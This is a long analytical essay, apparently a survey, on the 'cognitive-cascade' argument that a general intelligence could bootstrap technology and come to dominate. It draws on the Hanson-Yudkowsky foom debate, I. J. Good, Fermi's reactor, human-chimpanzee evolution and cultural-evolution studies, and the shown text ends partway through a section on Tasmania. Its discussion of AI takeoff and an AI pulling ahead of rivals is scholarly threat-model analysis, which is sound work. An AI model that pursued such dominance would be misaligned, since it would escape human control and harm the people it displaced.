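# The cognitive-cascade argument: general intelligence, technology and rapid growth in capability

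## What the argument claims

Proponents of the cognitive-cascade argument hold that a general intelligence with only basic means of acting on the world could build a technological civilisation and then come to dominate activities that nobody had designed it for. General intelligence here means the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including domains that had no part in shaping the mind. Human beings are the usual example, since a species that foraged for most of its existence now designs microchips and flies aircraft. Critics answer that the power attributed to minds comes largely from accumulated tools, knowledge, institutions and people.

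The argument has no canonical text and no settled name, and "cognitive cascade" is a label of convenience. Its pieces lie scattered across old papers on machine design, forum threads and a long blog debate of late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which makes up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" stands for an AI that improves its own capabilities very quickly.) It is tempting to accept or dismiss such an argument whole. It has four steps, though, and any of them can fail while the others stand:

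1. Generality: a mind can be general enough to learn any craft or science.
2. Bootstrapping: modest actuators are enough for such a mind to make better ones. An actuator is any means by which a mind changes the world, such as a hand, a robot arm, a network connection or a person who follows instructions.
3. Acceleration: each gain makes the next one easier, so growth is rapid.
4. Dominance: the mind ends up on top in niches that others held before. A niche is a way of making a living in an environment and, by extension, any domain of activity in which agents compete.

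### How each step could fail

The argument depends heavily on what "general" intelligence includes. In a forum exchange from the end of 2014 or later, one participant held that a machine is not generally intelligent if it cannot work out how to travel to new places and reproduce itself from local materials. Another replied that, on this definition, nobody yet knows whether humans are generally intelligent, because no human group has managed it either. The reply seems right. If "general" already means "able to build a civilisation anywhere", the argument is true by definition and no evidence can bear on it. The useful version of the claim is about learning alone. It also does not require a view on consciousness. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) point to chess programs as evidence that a machine can pursue goals intelligently without being conscious.

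The first participant then stated the bootstrapping step informally: with enough planning and time, "nearly any physical effector could be used to bootstrap your ...". (An effector is an actuator.) Hands can chip a stone blade, a blade can shape a bow drill, and many rounds later a lathe cuts the screws for a more accurate lathe. The claim depends mostly on the planning and time. The same participant thought that ordinary humans could settle other stars this way, though the first ships probably wouldn't leave for hundreds of years. This is a claim about what is possible, not how fast it would happen. The other participant doubted even that. Human industry came after millions of years of biological evolution and thousands of years of cultural evolution inside Earth's biosphere, and this participant asked why anyone should expect one isolated shipload of people, or one isolated machine, to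 repeat it.

*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses "cascade" for a series of different advances in which one leads to another. In one example, farming brought a settled and repeatable way of life, which led to regular trade, then records of debt, and then writing. Yudkowsky guessed that a cascade of improvements also separated human brains from those of chimpanzees. Even a search that proceeds at a constant rate can produce what looks like a jump in the historical record, if each find happens to lie close to a better one.

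Hanson tested the same idea on an imaginary company called UberTool. The company picks a set of tools that help to improve one another, improves them repeatedly in secret, and emerges with costs so low that it could "enter and dominate most industries". Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working, and he was sceptical himself. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had effects large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy substantially.

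Hanson also gave a real example. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed without having displaced any competitors. Hanson did not blame this on a few missing insights, because he thought most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how fast a competitor's output becomes its own input and how much early wins help to secure later ones. He argued that human brains had an advantage over Engelbart's group in both respects. One failed project is weak evidence for either view. Engelbart's tools did not change his team's brains, so the case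 is better evidence that small groups with good tools won't pull ahead than that minds able to redesign themselves won't.

Rapid growth alone does not guarantee dominance, because rivals may grow just as fast. Hanson and Yudkowsky listed conditions that widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the rest, and Hanson gave special weight to information leaks. The form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated every other form, whereas farming and industry had far less one-sided results. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to latecomers in farming and industry being able to copy the leaders much more easily than early forms of life could.

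### What it is that grows

"Capability" can refer to three things in this debate. The first is the mind itself, meaning how well it learns and reasons. The second is the stock of knowledge, which can grow without any change in minds, as when a society discovers more after acquiring writing and full-time specialists. The third is the physical base of tools, machines and energy supply, which takes materials and time to enlarge. Growth in each can help the others grow, but they can grow at different rates, since someone can copy a library of blueprints in an afternoon and still wait years for the factory to be built.

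The best-known argument about runaway growth concerns only the mind. The statistician I. J. Good made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper usually dated to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make.

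Good's passage infers that better minds would produce still better minds. It does not address who would mine the metal and build the improved machines. His earlier IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), described a broader change, in which people hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. Later writers mostly took up the narrower version. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report by Yudkowsky, starts from Good's paragraph and asks how fast a mind's cognitive power would grow if the mind reinvested that power in improving it further.

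The cognitive-cascade argument depends on growth in knowledge and machinery, which Good's passage does not argue for. Unlike Good's argument, it does not require the mind itself to improve, since a mind of fixed ability might, in principle, work its way from stone tools to steel ones. An intelligence explosion and a cascade could therefore each occur without the other. For example, a program could become brilliant but set off no cascade because it lacked the equipment to make further progress.

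### The multiplication factor

Growth of any of these kinds needs a feedback loop to sustain itself, meaning a process that takes its own output as input, but most such loops fade out. Yudkowsky used the story of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942, to show why some keep going.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, and some strike other uranium atoms and split them. The multiplication factor, written k, is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. Suppose that k is below one. A single event then triggers k further events on average, those trigger k² more, and so on, and the total comes to

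1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k).

The total is 2 for k = 0.5, 10 for k = 0.9, and roughly 1,700 for k = 0.9994, which is large but still finite. At k = 1 the total grows without limit, and above 1 each round is larger than the one before.

Observers in the squash court could watch this happen. According to the US Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which draws on the recollections of those present, Fermi had a neutron-absorbing control rod pulled out in stages. At each stage the counters sped up, and then the trace on the chart levelled off at a height he had predicted. In the afternoon he ordered the rod pulled out another foot, and the trace kept climbing.

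Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, k reached 1.0006 and, in Yudkowsky's telling, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, a rise of about sixteen-thousandfold. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) instead reports that the pile ran critical for only 4.5 minutes, but the point of the story doesn't depend on the duration. Values of 0.9994 and 1.0006 differ by only about a tenth of one per cent, but growth stops by itself only when k is below 1, so anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong.

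Whether growth sustains itself does not determine how fast it goes. At k = 1.0006 a quantity needs about 1,155 rounds to double, so a doubling time of two minutes implies that a round lasted about a tenth of a second on average. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, explains that growth near the threshold was so slow because a small percentage of the neutrons emerge with a delay. With a control rod only one centimetre beyond the critical position, the intensity took about four hours to double. In technology, too, a factor above one means that improvements keep coming, but a round may take days if it consists of editing software and years if it consists of building a plant.

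### Why the pile is an inexact analogy

Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact himself. A pile repeats one kind of event over and over, whereas each discovery happens once and differs from the last. A programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code again and again, and nobody can repeat Newton's achievement to obtain a calculus that is twice as powerful. Discoveries also lack a common unit, which makes it hard to count how many of them it takes to produce another. He suggested that one might still stand a long way back from a self-improving AI and ask for its average multiplication factor. (Economists do study where productivity growth comes from, under the name of endogenous growth, and some have estimated this kind of feedback for AI research.)

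An average of that sort can change over time. If researchers find the easy improvements first, the factor falls as they go, and a process that began above one can fall below it. That would explain why Hanson's bursts of mutual improvement tend to run out. The factor could also rise. Yudkowsky used the word "insight" only for a piece of knowledge that reduces the effort needed to solve a whole range of problems, and a major insight might raise the factor above one again in a stalled field.

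A reader commenting on the essay raised another difference. Fermi had a precise model and had tested it. His colleagues built thirty smaller piles first, and as the final one went up they measured its activity every night to predict the layer at which it would become critical. The reader thought the story therefore favoured Hanson, who at least claimed to have a model. Another commenter objected that a rough line through a few historical events is hardly comparable to Fermi's physics, and added that Yudkowsky had no numbers either. Both seem to have a point. The pile shows that a small change in a regular process can have an enormous effect, but it gives no reason to think that any particular mind or AI system is close to such a threshold.

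### Three ways to depend on a technological base

The pile also needed a great deal of prior industry before its reaction could sustain itself, a point the cascade argument tends to pass over. The Nuclear Museum puts the materials at 771,000 pounds of graphite, 80,590 pounds of uranium oxide and 12,400 pounds of uranium metal. Until November 1942, manufacturers could not supply uranium metal of the required purity in any appreciable amount. The equivalent for a mind is its technological base, meaning the tools, machines, energy supply, recorded knowledge and skilled people available to it when it starts.

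Such a base may be a precondition for growth. Below the critical size, the pile would never have become self-sustaining, however long the team waited, and a mind without smelters, textbooks or colleagues might likewise never start to improve. Or the base may only set the speed of growth, as the delayed neutrons did, so that a poorly equipped mind reaches the same level much later. Or it may limit how far growth can go. Ten days after the first run, the team took the pile up to about 200 watts. The reaction could have grown further, but Smyth reports that the team went no higher because the radiation endangered people in and around the building. An AI might similarly improve quickly and then stall when it needs more than the existing power stations and chip factories can supply.

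People who disagree about the cascade argument often disagree about which of these relations holds. The forum commenter who thought only planning and time were needed assumed that the base affects speed, while the one who brought up Earth's biosphere suspected that the base is a precondition. It is not always clear from the evidence which is right, since a group that has made no progress after ten years may be slow or permanently stuck. The difference still matters a good deal for AI. If a large base is a precondition, an AI with access to human industry would already have it, so the critics' point would count mainly against a mind that starts from nothing.

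### The cases

Eight cases bear on the argument. Four come from human evolution and history: the divergence of humans from chimpanzees, the fate of people cut off from technology they had inherited, the long passage from foraging to industry, and the ways in which better technology did or did not lead to dominance over others. The other four concern AI: a system that starts with access to human infrastructure, AI systems that improve AI on a fixed stock of hardware, agents that build up technology inside game worlds, and a machine economy without human workers. The main questions for each case are how fast capability grew or could grow, and whether a better mind, more knowledge or a larger physical base drove the growth. It also matters how much technology had to exist first, and whether that technology was a precondition for growth, limited its speed or set a ceiling on it.

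## Humans and chimpanzees

Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor some six or seven million years ago. Chimpanzees now number a few hundred thousand at most and live in the forests and savannas of equatorial Africa. Humans number about eight billion, and their choices will largely determine whether chimpanzees survive. Proponents of the cascade argument rely on this case more than any other because it is the only known instance of a general intelligence arising, and because the biological change looks far too small to explain the change in power.

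The case is hard to interpret because humans acquired better minds, a stock of tools and accumulated knowledge in a single lineage, with no control group. Most of the dispute is about how much each contributed to human capability.

### A cascade in the human line

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed at how the change happened. Chimpanzees already have to predict what other chimpanzees will do. He suggested that getting better at this also made human ancestors better at modelling themselves. Self-modelling supported recursion (putting a thought inside another thought of the same kind), and recursion made language possible. Language led to politics, which rewarded people who could outwit others, and people eventually came to prefer witty mates. Yudkowsky ended the list with "or something" and claimed no authority on the subject. The order of these changes is hard to establish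 from fossils.

His main point would largely hold even if all the details were wrong. He argued that humans surpassed chimpanzees through a series of improvements, each of which made the next more likely, rather than through any single one. He compared this to falling up a flight of stairs. In chimpanzees, the series never began.

Such a cascade differs from the repeating cycle in Fermi's pile. It also differs from an insight, a single change that makes many later adaptations easier. Yudkowsky thought evolution was bad at producing insights. In one of his parables, some creatures need arithmetic to survive. They evolve the ability to add 5 to things, then a separate ability to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on. Eventually these special cases cover almost everything the creatures encounter, so an individual who could add any two numbers would have no advantage. Evolution does occasionally produce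 an insight, such as the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. It can build far more kinds of protein than it built when it first evolved.

If a long cascade produced human intelligence, AI engineers may need to find many separate improvements, and they would probably see useful intermediate results. If something closer to an insight produced it, one discovery might account for most of the gain in capability. Yudkowsky described hominid evolution as a cascade, but he also expected programmers with insights into intelligence to gain sudden advantages over programmers without them. The chimpanzee case can't settle the question alone because, as he noted, the sample size is one and natural selection works very differently from human thought.

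### What brain evolution implies about returns

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) made a claim that is easier to test. He asked how much cognitive improvement each further stretch of natural selection had produced. If brains had become much harder to improve as they got better, each gain should have taken far longer than the one before. By his rough dates, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and only about 1.8 million to get from there to *Homo sapiens*. One can object that the two steps may not have been equally large. Yudkowsky responded by pointing to tools, campfires, throat shapes and a graph of brain size that rises in a straight line or curves slightly upward, though he admitted that this answer was partly hand-waving.

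Yudkowsky also argued from the brain's energy use. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and further thinking brought hardly any benefit, natural selection would keep the saving and brains would shrink. Instead, human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concluded that better-organised brains had made extra brain tissue more worth having, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. He did not derive any numbers from this. The width of the birth canal may have limited brain size, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than people do today.

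Perhaps, though, selection on brains became much more intense in the human line, so that large gains merely reflect a large effort. Yudkowsky thought that selection probably had intensified, but he used some population genetics to limit how far this could rescue the case for diminishing returns. Take a mutation that raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction s, in a population of N individuals. Its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2s, and the spread takes about

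2 ln(N) / s generations.

A mutation with a 3% reproductive advantage has a 6% chance of spreading through a population of 500,000, and the spread takes about 875 generations. If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance would be 0.06% and the spread would take about 87,500 generations, or 1.75 million years at twenty years per generation. So human brains can't have evolved to their present state through a long sequence of mutations that each gave almost no advantage.

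However, the formula concerns fitness, and a small gain in thinking might bring a large gain in fitness if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems even slightly cleverer. Yudkowsky granted that such sexual selection would weaken the inference to AI, since being slightly better at a task like protein folding brings no disproportionate reward. This concession is somewhat awkward for him because the cascade he described in 2008 ended with sexual selection for wit.

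He also considered whether the episode might have been a fluke. On planets where intelligence never evolves, there is nobody to notice its absence, so its appearance on Earth does not show that it evolved easily. But if the path to intelligence contained several extremely improbable steps, then on the few planets that complete them all, the steps should be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history, even if some are much harder than others. An interval of a few million years out of several billion is therefore unlikely to contain one. If luck was involved, it probably came much earlier, perhaps with the first self-replicating life or the first multicellular organisms.

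Yudkowsky argued that natural selection applied fairly steady pressure from outside and produced fairly steady improvement. An AI that did its own research would apply more pressure as it improved, so its growth would accelerate. Below some level of ability it would get stuck, as he thought all AI systems of 2013 did. The inference requires the difficulty of increasing intelligence to change in roughly the same way for engineers as for evolution. Yudkowsky said that if engineers took eighty years to match *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them take another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their neural architecture. He accepted that this was possible. AI might also never pass through a stage comparable to *Homo erectus*, since chess programs overtook the best humans without acquiring an ape's abilities.

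### One brain design

A more recent version of the argument relies more on what the human brain can do than on how quickly it evolved. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes observed that humans invented farming, science, computers and rockets without any change to the design of their brains, although none of these has a straightforward connection to life on the African savannah. He thinks that the cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, is more or less a single learning algorithm carried out by about a hundred million similar units. Even if he is wrong about this, the instructions for building a brain have to fit into a fairly small genome. Byrnes concluded that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that AI researchers have yet to find it.

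Byrnes therefore expects that a future AI built on principles like the brain's will be able to learn new fields by itself, whereas many people expect that a person or another AI will have to adapt AI to each industry. He compares such an AI to humans. The world's eight billion people share basically one brain design, and a person who wants to learn industrial design or pilot an unfamiliar robot can work out how. He does not expect the same of large language models, which are trained mainly to predict text, because he thinks they rely too heavily on imitating what people have written.

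He thinks that once AI of the new kind does anything impressive enough to look like a path to general intelligence, it might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research, over zero to two calendar years, to become superhuman in essentially every domain. He puts the research implied by *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models automate AI research, at millions of person-years. He guesses that training could run on something like a single gaming graphics card. None of these estimates depends on AI improving itself.

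This estimate covers only the time after the new kind of AI first looks impressive. Byrnes expects most of the work to come before then, partly because the AI will have to do things that language models can't before it gets much attention. He compares it with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human was hard, but getting it well beyond that level took little extra work. A delay between "impressive" and "superhuman" would require some bottleneck, and he can't see what it would be.

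Readers disputed nearly every part of this in the comments on the post. One expected that a weak, inefficient version of any new method would appear first, on a large computing cluster, and would automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. The same reader argued that a simple core doesn't imply quick development, because modern language models took many years to build even though, in this reader's view, a thirty-page guide could explain their core. For AlphaZero, the reader estimated that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes perhaps 30 to 300 times as much computing power, which could be considered either small or large.

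Another objection was based on how evolution works. Natural selection keeps small changes that help immediately, so each component of the human brain's algorithm must have been useful when it first appeared. If there are, say, twenty such components, researchers might find a few, get an AI that is expensive or about as capable as an unskilled worker, and then spend a long time looking for the rest. Someone else replied that reverse engineering may not produce something useful at each step, even if the original development did. Engineers developed the steam engine through a long series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

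Byrnes answered that an AI missing important components would do nothing that language models can't already do, so it would not yet count as impressive. This protects the estimate partly by definition, because any difficulty that turns up can count as part of the work done before the AI is impressive, which the estimate excludes. The figure of 0 to 30 person-years is then little guide to how long the whole project would take, though it still implies that the world would get very little warning.

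Another reader questioned whether machine learning is missing anything. Several quite different neural-network designs now perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind most language models. This might mean that scale matters more than any undiscovered principle. On this view, machine learning may already have found much of what the cortex does.

The evidence from humans also has a gap. People with essentially modern brains have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, and none of them farmed until about 10,000 years ago. People developed farming and rockets without needing a different brain design. But no single person invented either from scratch, and everyone who contributed had first spent years learning from others.

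### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

Researchers who study human evolution have a similar disagreement. John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced the idea of a "cognitive niche" in *The Reconstruction of Hominid Behavioral Evolution through Strategic Modeling* (1987). Plants and animals defend themselves with thorns, poisons, speed and camouflage, which take many generations to evolve. Humans can reason about cause and effect to devise a trap or a way of removing a poison within one lifetime, which is too fast for the plants and animals they eat to evolve a defence.

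Steven Pinker developed the idea in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010). He argued that practical intelligence, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Know-how is unusually good to trade because the giver keeps it, and language makes it easy to share. He also proposed that minds that evolved for foraging can do science because people extend concepts of space, force and social exchange to abstract subjects by metaphor, and can combine old ideas into an unlimited number of new ones. This is close to what the first step of the cascade argument requires.

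Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich replied in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) that individual cleverness could not have enabled people to live in nearly every habitat on Earth. An Arctic forager needs warm clothing, shelter, a way to make light and heat with hardly any wood, and weapons and boats for hunting at sea. No one could invent all of that in a lifetime. People learn it from others, often without knowing why each step matters, and small improvements accumulate because learners tend to copy whoever does best. The paper cited explorers who starved where local people lived comfortably.

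Both sides accept that humans are individually cleverer than chimpanzees and that they learn from each other. They disagree about which of these explains more of the difference between the species. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Henrich combined the two in a feedback loop. A larger stock of useful techniques favoured brains that were better at learning them, and those brains could maintain a larger stock. He thought that most species never enter the loop, because the drawbacks of a big brain outweigh its benefits when there is little to learn, and there is little to learn without big brains. Life on the ground might have helped our ancestors overcome this obstacle by freeing their hands and bringing them together in larger groups, though Henrich regarded this as speculative.

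His loop is also a cascade, but in it the better mind requires the technological base as well as producing it. That would count against the idea that intelligence alone can take a bare mind to a civilisation.

### Apes, monkeys and small children

If humans simply had more general intelligence than other apes, we might expect even small children to outperform them on every type of problem. To test this, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as copying a solution someone had just demonstrated or working out what another individual was trying to do.

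On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, while both ape species scored between 33% and 36%. The researchers concluded that humans have specialised early social skills for learning from their group, and that these later help them develop other skills.

This is good evidence that, at least early in life, the two species differ more in some abilities than in others. It is weaker evidence about adults. Two-year-olds' brains still have a lot of growing to do, and adult humans would far outperform chimpanzees on physical problems too, whether through brain development or years of learning. The experimenters were also human, which probably made the social tasks easier for the children.

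Lewis Dean and colleagues tested more directly whether knowledge accumulates, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). They gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, each of which built on the one before and released a better reward. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and four more had reached the second. After 53 hours, none of the capuchins had reached the third stage and two had reached the second. The 35 children, aged three or four, had only two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the third stage.

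The children taught one another, mostly by telling each other what to do. They also copied each other's actions more closely and gave away some of the stickers they had won, and the children who received more of this help got further. The researchers did not see this combination of behaviours in the chimpanzees or the capuchins. The cultural account would predict the correlation between help and success, though the correlation doesn't prove that the help caused the success. The experiment also goes a small way towards separating an individual's ability to solve a problem from a group's ability to build on the solution.

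More recent work has made the boundary between humans and other animals less sharp. In *Chimpanzees Use Social Information to Acquire a Skill They Fail to Innovate* (2024), Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues left a puzzle box with two groups of chimpanzees, 66 animals in all. None solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others later learned the solution. In *Bumblebees Socially Learn Behaviour Too Complex to Innovate Alone* (2024), Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bees a two-step puzzle box. Colonies without a trained demonstrator failed to open it, even with up to 24 days of access. To train the demonstrators, the researchers had to add a temporary reward after the first step, but five of fifteen bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps without that reward.

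An animal without a large brain can learn from others a skill that it would probably never discover for itself, but a single learned skill is not a technology that keeps improving. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in *Human Culture Is Uniquely Open-Ended Rather than Uniquely Cumulative* (2024) that other species do accumulate changes in their traditions, and that human culture differs in having no evident limit to what it can produce. If they are right, the important threshold was whatever allowed accumulation to continue, rather than the first appearance of cumulative culture. That could have been a change in individual minds, such as the ability to combine ideas without limit that Pinker emphasised.

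### Was anything selecting for technology?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano explains the jump in a way that does not depend on which of these accounts is right. In a 2018 essay, quoted at length in Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), he argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection had hardly ever favoured being good at it. A chimpanzee's daily life does not depend much on making tools, doing science or accumulating culture. There may therefore have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at all of these but that selection did not favour. On this account, traits under selection change gradually, while other traits can change abruptly as a side effect. Christiano expects the usefulness of AI to grow more smoothly because developers constantly select for it.

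Alexander illustrates this with a company that designs better and better products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it does set one up, its sales go from almost nothing to millions. Nobody should expect the same jump from a company that had been trying to sell its products all along. Richard Ngo named this the "changing selection pressures argument" in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), and was disappointed that such an influential argument had received so little scrutiny.

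Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless for technology because they are not general. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that no animal's ancestors had to deal with, so natural selection could never have adapted a creature to each subject separately. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough for all these subjects. He accepted that progress might look different when developers aim for generality directly. But he took the human case as strong evidence that a fairly small change to an ape's brain can produce a very wide range of abilities at once, and Christiano's argument doesn't rule out that possibility.

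The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because selection pressures can explain why the change did not evolve earlier, while the structure of the problem explains why it had such wide effects. In a forum discussion, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?*, one participant thought that such changes obviously existed, since humans would otherwise be unlikely to have evolved. The participant was unsure whether people building AI would overlook equally simple and powerful changes.

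People sometimes overlook simple improvements for a long time. Byrnes mentions wheels on suitcases, though he concedes that such cases are rare when the potential profits are very large. AI now attracts enormous investment, which supports Christiano's view. But developers can only pursue improvements they know how to look for, and money does not guarantee that they will find the right idea. Language models became useful well before anyone could call them superhuman at everything, much as Christiano's view would suggest. Byrnes's prediction concerns a different kind of AI, so their history doesn't refute it.

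The evolutionary timescale can also make the jump look more relevant than it is. Alexander dates the start of animal intelligence to about 500 million years ago and the start of AI research to 1955. Scaled proportionally, the seven million years between the chimpanzee-like ancestor and modern humans would correspond to about one year of AI research. He calls this scaling very forced, and after the debate he thought the chimpanzee analogy should not be given much weight. That seems fair for dates and growth rates. The chimpanzee comparison is better evidence that a broad jump in ability can happen than that one will happen in AI.

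In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope rejects an analogy between evolution and AI training. According to the analogy, evolution produced human learning, which then improved human capabilities far faster than evolution could, and training an AI might likewise produce an inner process that improves capabilities far faster than the training does. Pope argues that the human jump had an unusual cause. For most of animal history, nearly everything an individual learned was lost when it died, because genes do not record it. Progress sped up enormously once people could pass on much of what they had learned. AI training has no comparable waste for a new process to eliminate, since developers can keep what a model has learned and build on it. Pope's reasoning depends on the cultural account of human progress being at least roughly correct.

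### Could software copy either advantage?

Some participants in the debate think it matters little for AI whether individual intelligence or shared knowledge put humans ahead of chimpanzees. If it was intelligence, programmers can try to build a more intelligent program, and if it was shared knowledge, a program can read what humans have written and pass what it learns to copies of itself. Short lives, slow speech and the need to educate every child from the beginning limit human culture, but they need not limit software.

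Yudkowsky had worked through a version of this in 2013 as a series of objections and replies. Humans differ from chimpanzees partly in being more numerous and able to communicate, and the more of the difference one attributes to those factors, the less is left for better brains to explain. If the ability to accumulate knowledge was a threshold that can be crossed only once, an AI can't gain from crossing it again. One reply is that humans may be barely over the threshold, and that thousands of copies of Einstein who could transfer complete skills directly to each other would be much further past it. But the first small amount of accumulation might also be worth more than all later improvements to it. Yudkowsky replied that the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than writing did, which would be unexpected if the big gain came only once. He was extremely sceptical that all the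 important thresholds lie in the past.

It seems that software could, in principle, have both advantages. The dispute still matters, because the two accounts lead to different expectations about speed and dominance.

If the human advantage over chimpanzees came mainly from better individual brains, a small group that found a better learning algorithm might have something nobody else could match, and its AI could pull ahead with little outside help. If the advantage came mainly from accumulated culture, an AI trained on human writing has already received much of the benefit, and so have the people who use it. To go further, it would have to produce new knowledge, and it could do that only as fast as it could run experiments and correct its mistakes, however quickly its copies shared the results. An AI slightly better than people at accumulating knowledge might speed up human civilisation without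 starting a separate one of its own.

A leading AI's rivals would also differ from the chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky observed fell further and further behind partly because genetic improvements in the human line could not spread to them. Rival people and companies could benefit from the information leaks that Hanson stressed, unless the AI's owners keep its discoveries secret or the AI is too far ahead for anyone to understand.

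The accounts differ most over a mind that starts with no inherited knowledge. Such a mind might rebuild much of technology by itself if individual intelligence matters most, but would first have to replace the work of thousands of generations if culture does. Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't show which account is right, because chimpanzees lack both the human brain and human culture. Isolated groups of people who lost part of their culture are a better test, because they still had human brains.

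## People cut off from inherited technology

In 1860 the explorer Robert Burke left a camp at Cooper's Creek, in the interior of Australia, to travel to the north coast and back. He took three men, a horse, several loaded camels and food for twelve weeks. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) uses the expedition to show that intelligence and good equipment can achieve little without local knowledge.

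The party reached the northern swamps in eight weeks, but ran short of food on the way back and began eating the pack animals. One man, Gray, died. Burke, William Wills and John King got back to the camp about four months after leaving it and found that their support crew had recently gone. They set off for the nearest outpost, 240 kilometres away, and soon ran out of supplies. The local people, the Yandruwandha, had plenty of fish, but the explorers could not work out how to catch any, even though they were travelling along a creek. They also failed to trap birds and rats. They lived on gifts of fish and on nardoo, a water fern whose spores the Yandruwandha made into bread. Burke and Wills died. King joined a Yandruwandha group and lived with them until a search party found him in September 1861.

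Nardoo filled the men's stomachs but made them ill. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, the plant contains an enzyme that breaks down thiamine (vitamin B1), and the explorers developed beri-beri, the disease caused by thiamine deficiency. Nobody in 1861 knew that vitamins existed, so the explorers could hardly have deduced what was wrong. The Yandruwandha did not know about vitamins either, but they had inherited a way of preparing the plant that removed the enzyme.

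The story is weaker evidence about what intelligence can do when it has time. Henrich and McElreath say the men had seven months in the desert before their supplies ran out, but they spent much of that time marching on food they had brought with them. They began to forage seriously only when they were already weak, and they had perhaps two months to learn. Burke was also a poor choice of leader. The Australian Book Review contrasts him with John McDouall Stuart and Augustus Gregory, who had the bushcraft he lacked. *The Aboriginal Story of Burke and Wills* describes how other expeditions recruited Aboriginal men to guide them and to find food and water. This suggests that many explorers knew cleverness could not replace local knowledge.

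In a similar case described by Henrich (2023), 27 experienced frontiersmen set off through the jungle of Darién, in Panama, in 1854. When their only fishhook broke, they could not catch fish, and they failed to make the spears, hooks and canoes that local people used routinely. But these are stories about expeditions that went wrong, and nobody has compiled a comparable list of parties that coped. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* treats the Burke story as a "motivational" narrative for theories of cultural evolution, which seems about right. The story makes it easy to believe that foragers depend on inherited knowledge, but it doesn't show what the same men would have managed in ten years, or their grandchildren after them.

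### Tasmania

Tasmania gives a much longer test. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich argued that the Tasmanians had lost skills because too few people were left to learn from one another.

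The best evidence of loss concerns bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. After about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites, though some archaeologists suspect that the earlier ones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replied that it would be just as puzzling if an island people in a cool climate had never taken up fishing.

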